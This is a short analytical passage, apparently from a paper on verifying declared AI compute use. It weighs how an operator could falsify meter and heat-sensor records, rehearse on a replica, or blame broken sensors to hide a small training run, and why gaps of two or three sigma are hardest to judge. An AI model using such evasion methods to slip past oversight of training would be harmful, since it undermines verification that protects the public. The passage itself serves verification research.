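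That argument is weakest in its assumption of independence. If the operator wrote all ten records, it could have checked them against one another first, and the 89% figure would not hold. The working paper acknowledges a similar problem with its own design, since an attacker can rehearse in secret on a replica. Deterrence also weakens if the operator expects the verifier to accept "the sensor was broken" every time, so the fault budget matters as much as the alarm level.

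For a large falsification, the two views hardly conflict. A 20σ gap between the utility's meter and the heat readings is not random error, though it could still come from a wrong transformer ratio, which a technician can check in an afternoon. The risk of a false accusation is greatest for gaps of two or three σ, where a small concealed training run and a badly calibrated flow meter look the same.
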